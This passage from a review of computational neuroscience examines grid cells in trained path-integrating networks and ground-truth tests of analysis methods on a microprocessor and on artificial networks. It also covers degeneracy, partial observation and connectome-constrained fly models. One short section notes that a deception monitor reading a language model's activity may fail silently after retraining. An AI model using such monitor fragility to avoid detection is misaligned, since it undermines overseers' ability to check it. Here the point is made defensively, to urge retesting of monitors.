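A network passed the path-integration test if its position error was below 10 centimetres. To look for grid cells, the researchers mapped where each hidden unit was active and calculated its grid score. They processed each map to bring out repetition, then compared the result with rotated copies of itself. A hexagonal lattice matches itself after turns of 60 and 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150. The score is the smallest gap between the strength of the match at either of the first two angles and at any of the other three.

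Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold. This criterion was generous, because a unit with a few blobs arranged in a triangle can score highly without a repeating pattern. They also searched mainly settings that had produced grids before.

Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few developed grid-like units. Networks trained to output Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates or plain Gaussian bumps did not develop lattices, even when they path-integrated accurately. Lattices appeared only when the targets were made from two bumps, and reliably only with one version of those targets. The network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* also path-integrates without grid cells.

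### How the target builds in a lattice

The version that worked is called a difference of softmaxes. A softmax takes a set of positive numbers and divides each by their total, so that they add up to 1. If d_i is the animal's distance from the centre of place cell i, the target for that cell is

p_i = exp(−d_i²/2σ₁²) / Σ_j exp(−d_j²/2σ₁²) − exp(−d_i²/2σ₂²) / Σ_j exp(−d_j²/2σ₂²)

where σ₁ is the width of the narrow bump and σ₂ the width of the wide one. The targets for all the place cells add up to zero wherever the animal is, because each half of the formula adds up to 1.

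Treating a hidden unit's activity across the box as a map helps explain why this produces a lattice. The outputs are weighted sums of these maps, so the most useful maps capture the most variation in the targets. Sorscher and colleagues showed that, if the place cells cover the box evenly, the best maps are approximately waves, with evenly spaced, parallel ridges of activity. A wave is more useful when its frequency is more strongly present in the targets.

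A plain Gaussian bump is made mostly of low frequencies, and its strongest component is a constant, which doesn't repeat at all. Subtracting a wide bump of equal volume removes the constant and weakens the lowest frequencies. With many evenly spread place cells, and ignoring the walls of the box, the strength of a wave with frequency k is proportional to

[exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)]²

This is zero when k is zero, rises to a peak and falls again. If the wide bump is twice as wide as the narrow one, the peak corresponds to a wavelength of about 6.5σ₁. When the narrow bump's width, σ₁, is 12 centimetres, one of the best settings, the wavelength is about 78 centimetres. The target therefore contains a preferred spacing before training begins.

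Waves at this frequency are equally useful in every direction, so the formula alone doesn't favour any particular lattice, but requiring activity to be non-negative favours a hexagonal one. Adding two equal waves at right angles gives a square lattice whose lowest points are 2 standard deviations below its average. Adding three equal waves 60 degrees apart can give a hexagonal lattice whose lowest points are only about 1.2 standard deviations below. The hexagonal pattern therefore needs a smaller constant added to keep it from going negative. Sorscher and colleagues prove more generally that a penalty on negative activity favours sets of three waves whose directions form an equilateral triangle.

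The explanation also accounts for two features of the sweep. Grid spacing increased with the width of the target bump, as the formula implies, so it resulted from the programmer's choice of width and was not a prediction about animals. Almost every network developed a single module, as expected from a target with one preferred frequency. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the width gradually to imitate a series of modules, the ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the 1.4 found in animals.

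Whether networks develop grids depends heavily on the exact form of the subtraction. Schaeffer and colleagues report that several earlier papers described a difference of two Gaussians with equal heights, but the code used softmaxes. (The 2023 article gives the softmax formula in its methods.) With equal heights, the wide bump has much more volume, so the constant doesn't cancel, and networks trained on this target didn't develop grids. The researchers then adjusted the heights to imitate the softmax version, but only one of 1,086 runs did at least as well as the softmax networks. Two runs that differed from it only in their random seed did poorly.

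Real place cells are also less uniform than the targets. Their firing fields vary in width, and many cells have several fields. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the softmax targets a range of widths and several fields each, the networks still path-integrated accurately but no longer developed grid cells.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that these results agreed with their theory. They wrote that hexagonal grids emerge robustly when the theory predicts them and don't emerge when it predicts they won't. On this view, thousands of failures with unsuitable targets are to be expected.

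In their 2023 rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues write that the reply misread them as alleging hidden fine-tuning. They had objected that researchers chose an improbable target because it produces grids, then presented the grids as a natural result of path integration. They also object that the theory concerns the frequencies in a target and has nothing to do with path integration.

The two groups also disagree about how sensitive the networks are to the width of the softmax target. According to the rejoinder, the reply found that grids survived changes in this width, but tested only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues had tested 8 to 20 centimetres and found that modest changes could eliminate the grids. Their networks had 1,024 units instead of 4,096, so they repeated the test with the larger size and got the same result.

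The dispute over Gaussian targets matters more, because a plain bump is easier to justify biologically. Sorscher and colleagues had reported square lattices from wide Gaussian targets and released code that produces them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a more complicated architecture, in which the grid-like units were not recurrently connected and dropout silenced half of them at a time. The lattices disappeared when they reduced the dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the training algorithm. They also trained the simpler networks on Gaussian targets with widths from 5 to 50 centimetres, and the units were no more grid-like than smoothed noise.

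The rejoinder also challenges the claim that non-negative activity selects hexagonal lattices. Replacing tanh with ReLU raised scores for hexagonal symmetry, but raised those for square symmetry even more, and both kinds of lattice appeared in the same networks. These networks had trained 20 times longer than the originals, so a lack of training can't explain the square lattices.

### What each side establishes

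Sorscher and colleagues explain well why certain targets favour grids. The sweep supports part of their explanation, since networks trained on a difference of Gaussians developed no lattices outside the range of settings the theory allows. But most of these networks also developed none inside that range, so the theory's condition is necessary for these targets but not sufficient. The result can also depend on the random seed, so "robustly" is too strong a word for it.

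Schaeffer and colleagues show that path integration isn't enough to produce grid cells in these networks. Sorscher and colleagues partly accept this. Their article's short summary calls outputs with a central peak and a surround "essential", though its highlights mention only path integration and non-negative activity.

As a control, Sorscher and colleagues also trained a one-layer feedforward network to reproduce the same kind of place-cell targets, with no velocity input and no memory. It developed hexagonal grids, provided that its activity and weights couldn't be negative. This network doesn't path-integrate, so path integration can't explain its hexagonal grids. Sorscher and colleagues note that the existence of grid cells doesn't imply path integration.

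Path integration does seem to affect how the lattices align, however. Dorrell and Whittington point out that models without it produce two groups of lattices, rotated 30 degrees from each other. When recurrent networks also have to path-integrate, the lattices line up, much as they do in a real module. Aligned lattices also make a module easier to update, because a given movement shifts activity from one cell to the same other cell wherever the animal is.

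A feedforward network with fixed memory could show whether this alignment requires recurrence or only the task. Sorscher and colleagues trained their recurrent networks on paths of 20 steps, so a feedforward network could do the same task if it received the starting position and all 20 velocities. If its lattices also aligned, the demands of path integration would explain the alignment better than recurrence would.

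The low success rate in the sweep depends partly on how many networks of each kind the researchers chose to train. If half the networks in a sweep have Cartesian targets, which never produce grids, the overall rate can't exceed 50%, however reliably the other half produce them. The success rate for each kind of target is more informative because it doesn't depend on that choice.

Dorrell and Whittington argue that sensitivity to settings doesn't rule out the theory either, because the brain could use the settings that work. They see the shape of the targets as a more serious problem, because plain Gaussian bumps fit real place cells better than bumps with a surround do. A theory that needs the surround predicts that place cells have one, which current evidence doesn't support.

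The trained networks' fit to recordings is not enough to support the original claim. Sorscher and colleagues predicted the activity of 778 entorhinal neurons from their network about as well as from the neurons of other animals. But random maps with the same average and covariance as the recorded ones predicted it just as well, so the fit may reflect general statistics more than a shared mechanism. This is similar to the dimensionality objection to encoding models.

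None of this shows that grid cells aren't for path integration. Separate evidence suggests that they are, including experiments in which mice with disrupted grid cells were worse at path integration. Responding to reviews published by *eLife*, Dorrell and Whittington agreed that they had overstated the strength of these experiments, but still think the evidence as a whole favours path integration.

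### Grids from other objectives

Later models have obtained grid cells without place-cell targets. Some use a distance-preserving loss, which trains the network so that a small movement always changes its activity by a proportional amount:

‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ ≈ s‖Δx‖

Here g(x) is the list of unit activities at position x, and s is a constant. *Hexagons all the way down* treats grid cells as a map that preserves distances and cites a model of this kind in which every unit was grid-like. It calls the connection with path integration weak in the early trained networks.

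Dorrell and Whittington show that one such loss also favours a band of frequencies. It compares only nearby places, within a distance the researcher sets. Slow waves hardly change over that distance and fast waves change too much, so an intermediate frequency does best. The researcher's choice of distance therefore again determines the spacing. Without path integration, the lattices again split into two groups.

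In another 2023 study, Schaeffer and colleagues used self-supervised learning, in which the network receives velocities but no target for its outputs. They trained the network with separate losses for giving different places distinct activity, preserving distances and limiting total activity. The network developed several modules with aligned lattices, which the earlier networks had not. The researchers chose these losses because theorists had already argued that grid cells store many positions efficiently and resist errors. That is a better reason than choosing a target because it happens to produce grids, but the method involves at least as many design choices as the one they criticised, so it needs the same kind of sweep.

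Dorrell and Whittington compare the ingredients more systematically. They calculate the best non-negative code for position while changing two requirements. One is whether the code must allow path integration, meaning that a given movement always updates the activity by the same rule. The other is how the objective rewards keeping places distinct. A "linear" objective goes on rewarding separation between places that are already easy to tell apart. A "nonlinear" one stops once they are distinct, so the code improves most by separating places that are still easy to confuse. With few neurons, the best codes were:

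| Objective | Path integration not required | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

With more neurons than positions, place cells were best in all four cases. Grid cells therefore appear when neurons are scarce and the code has to support path integration, and forming several modules also requires the nonlinear objective. This is a stronger argument for path integration than the original training results, because the grids disappear when only that requirement is dropped.

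The calculation uses a separate weight matrix for each movement, which isn't very realistic. Like a fixed-memory network, it can still help show what the task requires, but it can't identify the circuit that does the updating. It also leaves out a class of real cells that respond to a combination of grid position and direction. In the hand-built models, these cells shift the activity pattern, and measurements of connections in animals match that arrangement.

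Standard recurrent networks don't seem to use the same mechanism. Dorrell and Whittington describe studies in which units with striped maps did most of the path integration, and the networks could path-integrate without their grid cells. Chu and colleagues explained in 2025 that the networks do this by splitting two-dimensional movement into separate one-dimensional problems. Sorscher and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing the most grid-like units from their network did much more damage than removing the irregular ones. This unresolved conflict is a reason not to assume that grid-like units have the same function in a network as in a brain.

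*Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing is explained by a neural sequence* uses a mathematical proof instead of training networks. It proves that cells which encode paths as sequences of activity must fire at regularly spaced places. The most economical solution has seven cells and a hexagonal lattice. The proof's assumptions may be wrong for real brains, but they are easier to examine than the many choices made in training a network.

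The trained networks have had at least one success that nobody appears to have designed. According to one of the *eLife* reviewers, a 2025 study by Redman and colleagues found small differences in spacing and orientation among real grid cells in the same module. The network of Sorscher and colleagues had differences that loosely matched these. This match is better evidence than the hexagons, because the researchers hadn't chosen the training target to produce such differences.

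### Reporting how often a feature emerges

Researchers who find a brain-like feature in a trained network should report how often it appears across reasonable choices of architecture, target, training settings and random seed. They also need a standard for what counts as the feature. Here, comparing units with smoothed noise showed that some apparently grid-like units were no more regular than chance patterns.

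We can't tell from a sweep whether each choice is biologically plausible. Non-negative activity is easy to defend, so a feature that appears only with it may still be informative about brains. Identical place cells with negative surrounds are much harder to defend, so a feature that depends on them would be doubtful evidence even if it appeared in every run.

An *eLife* reviewer objected that researchers, including Sorscher and colleagues, were trying to identify the function of grid cells while also looking for settings that produce them. If researchers adjust the settings until grids appear, the grids are weak evidence for the proposed function. Dorrell and Whittington reply that every theory has parameters or assumptions, and that fitting them is a normal part of testing it. Both positions are reasonable if researchers then test the fitted model on something they didn't use to choose the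 settings, such as the variation within a module.

The same questions apply to the plume-tracking agents' signals for head direction and time since the last odour. Researchers could easily check the nine recurrent agents that Singh and colleagues left out of their analysis. Changing the rewards and architecture too would help show whether the task produces these signals or they depend on the training setup.

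## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Researchers can check whether a method for analysing brains gives correct answers by applying it to a system they already understand, which is called a ground-truth test. Large training sweeps show how often a brain-like feature appears in networks, but they don't check whether these methods are correct.

Such tests measure a method's error rates, which nobody can get from brains alone. Suppose a method identifies 90% of recurrent networks correctly but also labels 60% of feedforward networks as recurrent. If it labels a brain area as recurrent, the odds that the area is recurrent rise by a factor of only 1.5.

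We usually learn more when a method fails a ground-truth test than when it passes. The test systems tend to be smaller and less noisy than brains, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to do better on a brain, unless it relies on something the test system lacks. A method that passes may still fail under harder conditions.

### A microprocessor as the test subject

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know what all of the chip's circuits do, and the simulation gives the state of each of its 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) at every moment. The researchers treated starting up each of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a behaviour of the chip.

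Neuroscientists often infer what a brain area does from what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording did the same with a chip, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the other 385 stopped one or two. A researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might conclude that the transistors that stopped only Donkey Kong were specific to that game.

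If removing a transistor from a microprocessor stops only one of the three games tested, that doesn't show that the transistor is specialized for that game. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add binary digits, and each game's program determines which jobs it needs. For example, a transistor might carry a digit from one column of a sum to the next. If only Donkey Kong adds large enough numbers while starting up, removing the transistor stops only Donkey Kong, but a fourth game might need it too. The experiment shows that the game depends on the transistor, but it doesn't show what the transistor does.

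Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as addition. Anything similar is hard to arrange in an animal, because even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and movement.

Their other analyses had mixed results:

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is one physical type, used in different circuits |
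| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | The registers, which hold numbers, influence the accumulator, which also holds numbers, but in Pitfall there is no influence the other way | Influence runs both ways |
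| Summarising all the activity with a few patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

Several of these results are true, but even together they don't explain how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

Jonas and Kording say people should be careful about generalising from the chip to brains, since neurons have far more inputs than transistors and brains were not designed. But many of the differences make the chip easier to analyse, and they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. They also describe their study as a test of the "naïve use" of these methods. A neuroscientist would normally follow up a surprising lesion result with more experiments, and the study doesn't show how much those would reveal.

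### Trained networks as test subjects

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that artificial networks are better test subjects than a chip because they have more in common with brains. Their units add up weighted inputs, and their computations are spread over many units. A network has to meet the assumptions of the method being tested, so an ordinary network would be a poor test of a method for studying brain rhythms, because most networks have none. But it doesn't have to work the way a brain does, since a useful method should reveal the mechanisms of two animals that solve a task differently.

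Researchers know all of a trained network's weights but usually not its algorithm, so the network isn't a fully known system. Lindsay considers this an advantage. People who already know the answer may steer an analysis towards it, and hand-built test cases tend to contain the simple mechanisms that researchers expect. Lindsay would test a result with a further experiment instead of comparing it with a known answer.

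Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits with various kinds of visual noise added, and an analysis separates its activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If the analysis is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. Lindsay proposes four grades for a method's results: uninterpretable, suggestive but too vague to act on, precise enough to suggest an experiment, and confirmed by that experiment.

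When an analysis of a brain fails, researchers can blame an area they didn't record or a chemical they didn't measure. They have complete access to an artificial network, so the problem has to lie in the analysis or in what they expected it to reveal.

Silencing units in artificial networks has cast doubt on the common assumption that a neuron which responds selectively to something must be important for processing it. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe experiments on networks that classify images. A unit's selectivity for one class of image was a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy fell when the unit was silenced. Selectivity was also only weakly related to the fall in accuracy for the class most affected (a correlation of about 0.22 in size). Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

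### A known network in place of the brain

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether leaderboard scores could be used to identify a network that worked like the visual cortex. They replaced the brain recordings with activity from a known network.

The researchers used six image networks, including three convolutional ones, a transformer and the recurrent network CORnet-S. They treated each in turn as the target and measured how well encoding models based on all six predicted the activity of its units. The correct candidate generally had the same architecture and training images as the target but different random starting weights.

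The conditions were favorable because the networks had no noise and the researchers sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. By their estimate, experimenters typically have about 400 recording sites across four visual areas, whereas the primary visual cortex alone has about 35 million neurons.

For most target layers, the correct architecture had the highest median score, but for several layers of three targets, a different architecture scored highest. One of these targets was ResNet18, a feedforward network. CORnet-S, which is recurrent, sometimes predicted it best, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 was recurrent. The equivalence that Liao and Poggio described doesn't make this conclusion correct, because it requires layers that share their weights, and ResNet18's layers don't.

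Han and colleagues say that Kar et al. argued for recurrence partly on the basis of prediction scores. Han and colleagues' results weaken that part of the argument but not the part based on the 30-millisecond delay in the monkeys' brains, because their test did not include timing.

A second method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which images two systems treat as similar, without fitting a mapping between them. It did better, giving the correct architecture the highest score for every target, although some wrong ones scored nearly as high. The correct architecture's lead was generally clearer when the researchers used every unit in the target.

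In practice, no candidate will match the brain exactly, and researchers ask broader questions, such as whether the visual cortex works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, while a transformer uses attention to combine information from distant parts of it. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three target networks, excluding the targets' exact architectures from the candidates.

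The scores of the two families overlapped in almost every layer. With CKA, the difference between the families was not statistically significant in seven layers of each of two targets. An encoding study that compares one transformer with one convolutional network could therefore easily favour the wrong family, depending on which two networks it includes.

Photographs and images of synthetic objects separated the candidates better than textures and noise did, even for early layers. Brain-Score uses textures and noise to compare models of early visual areas.

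Perhaps the most worrying result is that AlexNet predicted recordings from monkeys about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. A network with exactly the right architecture might therefore score no higher than existing networks. Han and colleagues suggest testing architecture separately, through anatomy or through stimuli chosen to distinguish rival designs. For example, a network with only local connections should show less interaction between distant parts of an image than one with dense connections.

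Giving a model some anatomical information can also help it recover the circuit. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes models fitted to a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit. One model without wiring information largely missed the connections from one group of cells to another and instead relied on false loops within the second group. Another model, which started with a list of the connections that existed between the groups but not their strengths, recovered both the signs and the pattern of strengths.

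*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) found that recovering a system's hidden variables does not guarantee that a model has also recovered the rules by which they change. It tests models on the classic equations for how a neuron produces a spike. The models learn from the simulated neuron's voltage and the current entering it, but not from the other variables in the equations.

### Different networks with the same output

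Mechanisms are hard to recover partly because of degeneracy, meaning that different networks can produce the same output. Some differences are trivial, such as swapping two hidden units along with their connections, which only reorders the list of weights. Other differences would change what an experimenter records.

A two-layer linear network, which has no curved activation function, is enough to show this. Its hidden activity h and output y are

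h = W₁x

y = W₂h = W₂W₁x

Let A be any invertible matrix, meaning a linear transformation that can be undone. Replace W₁ with AW₁, and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The hidden activity becomes Ah, but the output is still

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x

because A⁻¹ undoes A.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units, each of which copies a different input, and the output weights are 1 and 2. If A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so the new output weights are −1 and 3.

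| Input | Original hidden activity | Original output | New hidden activity | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 + 2 = 5 | (7, 4) | −7 + 12 = 5 |
| (1, 3) | (1, 3) | 1 + 6 = 7 | (5, 4) | −5 + 12 = 7 |

Every hidden response has changed, and the two inputs now produce more similar hidden patterns. The cosine of the angle between the two patterns, a common measure of similarity, is 0.60 in the original network and 0.99 in the new one.

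Lesions also give conflicting results. With the input (3, 1), silencing the first hidden unit lowers the original network's output from 5 to 2 but raises the new network's output from 5 to 12. Both results are correct, but the task does not require a hidden unit to play either role.

Standard comparison methods would also give conflicting results for these networks. An encoding model with no penalty on its weights could predict either network's hidden activity perfectly from the other's, because A is a linear mapping, but a method that compares the similarities between inputs would show a large difference.

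Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full set of ideal solutions for two-layer linear networks. Many of these solutions allow almost any pattern of hidden activity. To illustrate this, the researchers chose one in which the hidden responses formed the shape of an elephant. They also altered a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits so that its hidden responses to 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer to any image in the training set.

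Two networks can also have identical hidden activity but compute different functions from it, because their output weights differ. In simulations, how well one network's hidden activity predicted another's depended mainly on which kinds of solution the two networks used, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

Noise in the weights narrows the choice of network. Noise in an output weight has a larger effect when the hidden unit feeding it is more active. In the example, the squared hidden activities for the two inputs add up to 20 in the original network and 106 in the new one. Noise in the first layer has a larger effect when the output weights are larger, and the squared output weights add up to 5 in the original network and 10 in the new one. The new network is therefore more sensitive to noise in both layers.

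Braun and colleagues proved that the linear solutions most robust to noise in the weights all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, which the task's data determine. Solutions that are robust to noise in the inputs, or that perform well on new data, don't necessarily share this pattern.

Real synapses fluctuate in strength, so brains may need this kind of robustness. If they do, a similarity between a network and a brain could reflect a shared need for robustness as well as a shared task. Synaptic noise might then be a useful biological constraint, though most discussions of plausibility omit it. However, training methods that keep weights small can have a similar effect.

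### Which solutions training finds

Training might reach only a few of a task's solutions, even if the task has infinitely many. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They combined four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, and trained each combination from 30 random starts.

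In one task, networks had to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three inputs. They stored the eight possible combinations as eight stable fixed points, which are hidden states that do not change until a new input arrives. Other, unstable fixed points directed the activity from one memory to another.

The arrangement of fixed points and the routes between them were very similar across architectures. The geometry of the activity varied much more, as measured by how well a linear transformation could align two networks' responses. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and activation function, even though they all performed the task well.

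The geometric measure could be misleading. In a task of adding up one of two noisy inputs, an untrained network could score as more similar to a trained one than two trained networks with different activation functions did to each other. A high similarity score between a network and a brain might likewise come from a shared response curve and have little to do with the task.

The shared fixed points look like a better basis for comparison, but there were exceptions. In the adding task, their arrangement differed between activation functions, and some architectures spread the running total over more dimensions of activity. For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These were fewer than 10% of the total, but omitting them makes the results look more uniform.

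Other studies have found more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings can reach qualitatively different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for a single task and recommends many independent training runs to separate robust mechanisms from accidents of one run.

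*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to search for unusual solutions. Training penalises each new network if its activity can be predicted linearly from that of earlier networks. The resulting networks held information in memory using patterns of activity that changed over time instead of fixed points. Some did better than ordinary networks under difficult new conditions. The shared fixed points therefore seem to reflect a bias in standard training as well as the requirements of the task. If a brain also has them, its learning process may have a similar bias.

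Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what makes solutions more or less varied. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks that involved memory, comparing two signals, producing rhythms and tracking position. They then compared the networks in three ways:

- For dynamics, they estimated the rule by which each network's activity changes over time, and compared the rules.
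- For weights, they matched up the units of two networks as closely as possible and measured the remaining differences.
- For behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors varied when trials or delays were twice as long as in training.

| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less | More | Less |
| Training that changes internal features more | Less | More | More |
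| Larger network | Less | Less | Less |
| Penalty that favours sparse or simply structured weights | Less | Less | Less |

(The result for larger networks comes from an experiment that held constant how much training changed their features.)

Cao and Yamins proposed that harder tasks should have fewer solutions. The results for dynamics support this, but the weights became more varied as tasks got harder. Two networks can therefore use similar dynamics on a hard task even if their weights are very different, so a mismatch in weights isn't good evidence of a different algorithm.

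Researchers can also use these results to make their models more consistent, but a penalty that makes 50 networks more alike may make them all resemble the brain less. Animals also differ in how they solve tasks, so Huang and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes want a varied set of networks to compare with the variation among animals.

### Missing neurons and mistaken connections

Recording activity is often easier than tracing connections, so neuroscientists have tried to infer the connections from the activity. But two neurons can be active together without being connected, for example when a third neuron drives both. If nobody recorded the third neuron, the other two may appear to be connected.

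Recording every neuron doesn't necessarily reveal how the neurons are connected. Das and Fiete's *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits* examines circuits in which feedback makes many neurons' activities strongly correlated. In such circuits, standard inference tends to find connections that don't exist when its statistical model differs from the real dynamics, as it inevitably does in practice (Fiete Lab, *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling*, 2020).

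Suppose neuron A's signal varies symmetrically around zero, and neurons B and C, which aren't connected to each other, each respond to its square. A researcher records all three and tries to remove A's influence by subtracting from B and C the best straight-line prediction based on A. The line explains none of their variation, because A's positive and negative values have the same effect. B and C remain perfectly correlated, so the researcher would wrongly infer a connection between them, however long the recording lasts.

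Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) suggests suppressing the network's activity with a simple input and recording while the activity is far from its usual state. This could reduce the bias in circuit inference, presumably because the neurons' activities are then less strongly correlated. It requires an intervention, but a much simpler one than stimulating every neuron separately.

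Another approach is to train a recurrent network to reproduce the recorded activity and then study the network in place of the circuit. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, warn that the fitted network may have the wrong mechanism if the recordings include only some of the neurons. This is normally the case, because even recordings of tens of thousands of neurons cover only a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits, according to *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*, a workshop version of the study.

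Imagine an unrecorded neuron u that keeps 90% of its activity from one step to the next, and a recorded neuron v that simply copies it:

u(t+1) = 0.9u(t)

v(t) = u(t)

Someone who records only v can fit its activity perfectly with

v(t+1) = 0.9v(t)

This model puts the feedback in v, although the real v has none. The difference appears only if an experimenter intervenes. Suppose u and v both start at 1 and the experimenter silences v for the second step. The real v returns to 0.81 at the third step because it is driven by u, which the silencing did not affect. In the model, v stays at zero because it depends on its own previous value.

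Testing the model on more recordings of undisturbed activity wouldn't reveal the mistake. A fitted network therefore needs either more complete data or a test in which researchers disturb the circuit and compare its response with the network's.

### Which problems remain in AI systems

Researchers with full access to an AI system don't have to infer connections from correlations, and no unrecorded unit can mislead them.

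Complete data on a system do not by themselves explain how it works. Jonas and Kording had the state of every transistor in the microprocessor they studied, and Barrett and colleagues note that artificial neural networks remain hard to understand even though researchers can measure everything in them. AlexNet, for example, has about 60 million adjustable parameters.

The same problem arises when researchers remove part of a language model. If the model can then no longer answer questions about chemistry, the part might store chemical knowledge, or it might do something more general that those questions happen to require. Testing the same removal on many unrelated tasks would help to distinguish these possibilities, just as testing a fourth game might have shown that the supposed Donkey Kong transistor was not specific to Donkey Kong.

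Many different networks could produce the same outputs. This degeneracy matters less to a researcher who wants to explain one model, because the researcher can examine that model's weights. It matters more when researchers apply the explanation to another model or to a later version of the same one.

In one simulation, Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder on a network's hidden activity, then let the weights drift among solutions with the same output. The decoder soon stopped working. A monitor that checks a language model's activity for signs of deception could fail in the same way after further training, even if the model's answers on ordinary tests stayed the same, so developers would need to retest the monitor after each update.

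A close match between the internal activity of two AI systems is also weak evidence that they will behave alike, because they may use the same information differently. Braun and colleagues could add hidden units with no outgoing connections, which change the recorded activity but not the output. In an AI system, researchers can check for such activity by altering it and seeing whether the output changes.

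## Adding real wiring, bodies and interventions

Many different networks can perform the same task or reproduce the same recordings, so researchers need further facts to rule some of them out. They can give a network the measured wiring of a real brain or have it control a simulated body. They can also disturb the animal and check whether the model predicts the effect.

### A network with the wiring of the fly's visual system

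A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them, traced from electron-microscope images. It doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly each neuron responds. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tried to estimate these values by training a network on a task.

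They modelled 64 types of cell in the fruit fly's optic lobe, which processes signals from the eye. The optic lobe repeats nearly the same circuit in hundreds of columns, so the researchers copied the measured wiring across 721 of them. The result was a recurrent network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, in which every unit corresponds to a real cell. The connection from neuron j to neuron i has the weight

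w_ij = s × α × n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses, s is +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition, and α is the strength of a single synapse. Leaving out the light that reaches the photoreceptors, the voltage V_i of a neuron follows

τ_i dV_i/dt = −V_i + r_i + Σ_j w_ij max(0, V_j)

where τ_i determines how quickly the neuron responds and r_i is its resting voltage.

The researchers took the connections, synapse counts and signs from measurements, and fitted α, τ and r by training. All cells of one type share the same τ and r, and all connections from one type to another share the same α, so the network had only 734 parameters to learn. Without the connectome it would have had more than a million.

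The task was to estimate how each part of the image moved in short film clips. A small feedforward network converted the model cells' activity into an estimate. This network received only the cells' current activity, so it couldn't detect motion by itself, and the fly circuit had to provide the memory of earlier frames.

Training used no recordings from flies. The researchers trained 50 versions of the model, concentrated on the ten that did the task best, and compared their activity with results from 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the optic lobe respond more when light gets brighter and others when it gets darker, and experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types. The median prediction was correct for all 32, and the version that did the task best was correct for 30. The models also identified the two groups of cells known to detect moving edges, T4 for bright edges and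 T5 for dark ones, and correctly predicted that the cells that provide their input don't respond to direction. The models made some errors, such as predicting the wrong sign for the response of Tm4 cells to small flashes of light.

To find out which constraints mattered, Lappalainen and colleagues removed them in turn.

| Model | Preference for brighter or darker | Response to direction |
|---|---|---|
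| Full wiring, trained | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random values for the unknown numbers | Accurate | Poor |
| Only which cell types connect, trained | Poor | Poor |
| Signs and individual connections but no synapse counts, trained | Accurate | Finds the direction-selective cells, but not their preferred directions |

The 32 correct preferences are therefore little evidence of whether the researchers chose the right task, because the wiring and signs were enough to produce them. Predicting the responses to direction required both the wiring and the training. Treating the four subtypes of T4 as one type, and likewise those of T5, did not worsen the predictions, but reducing all the cells to excitatory, inhibitory and mixed groups made them as poor as those of the random version.

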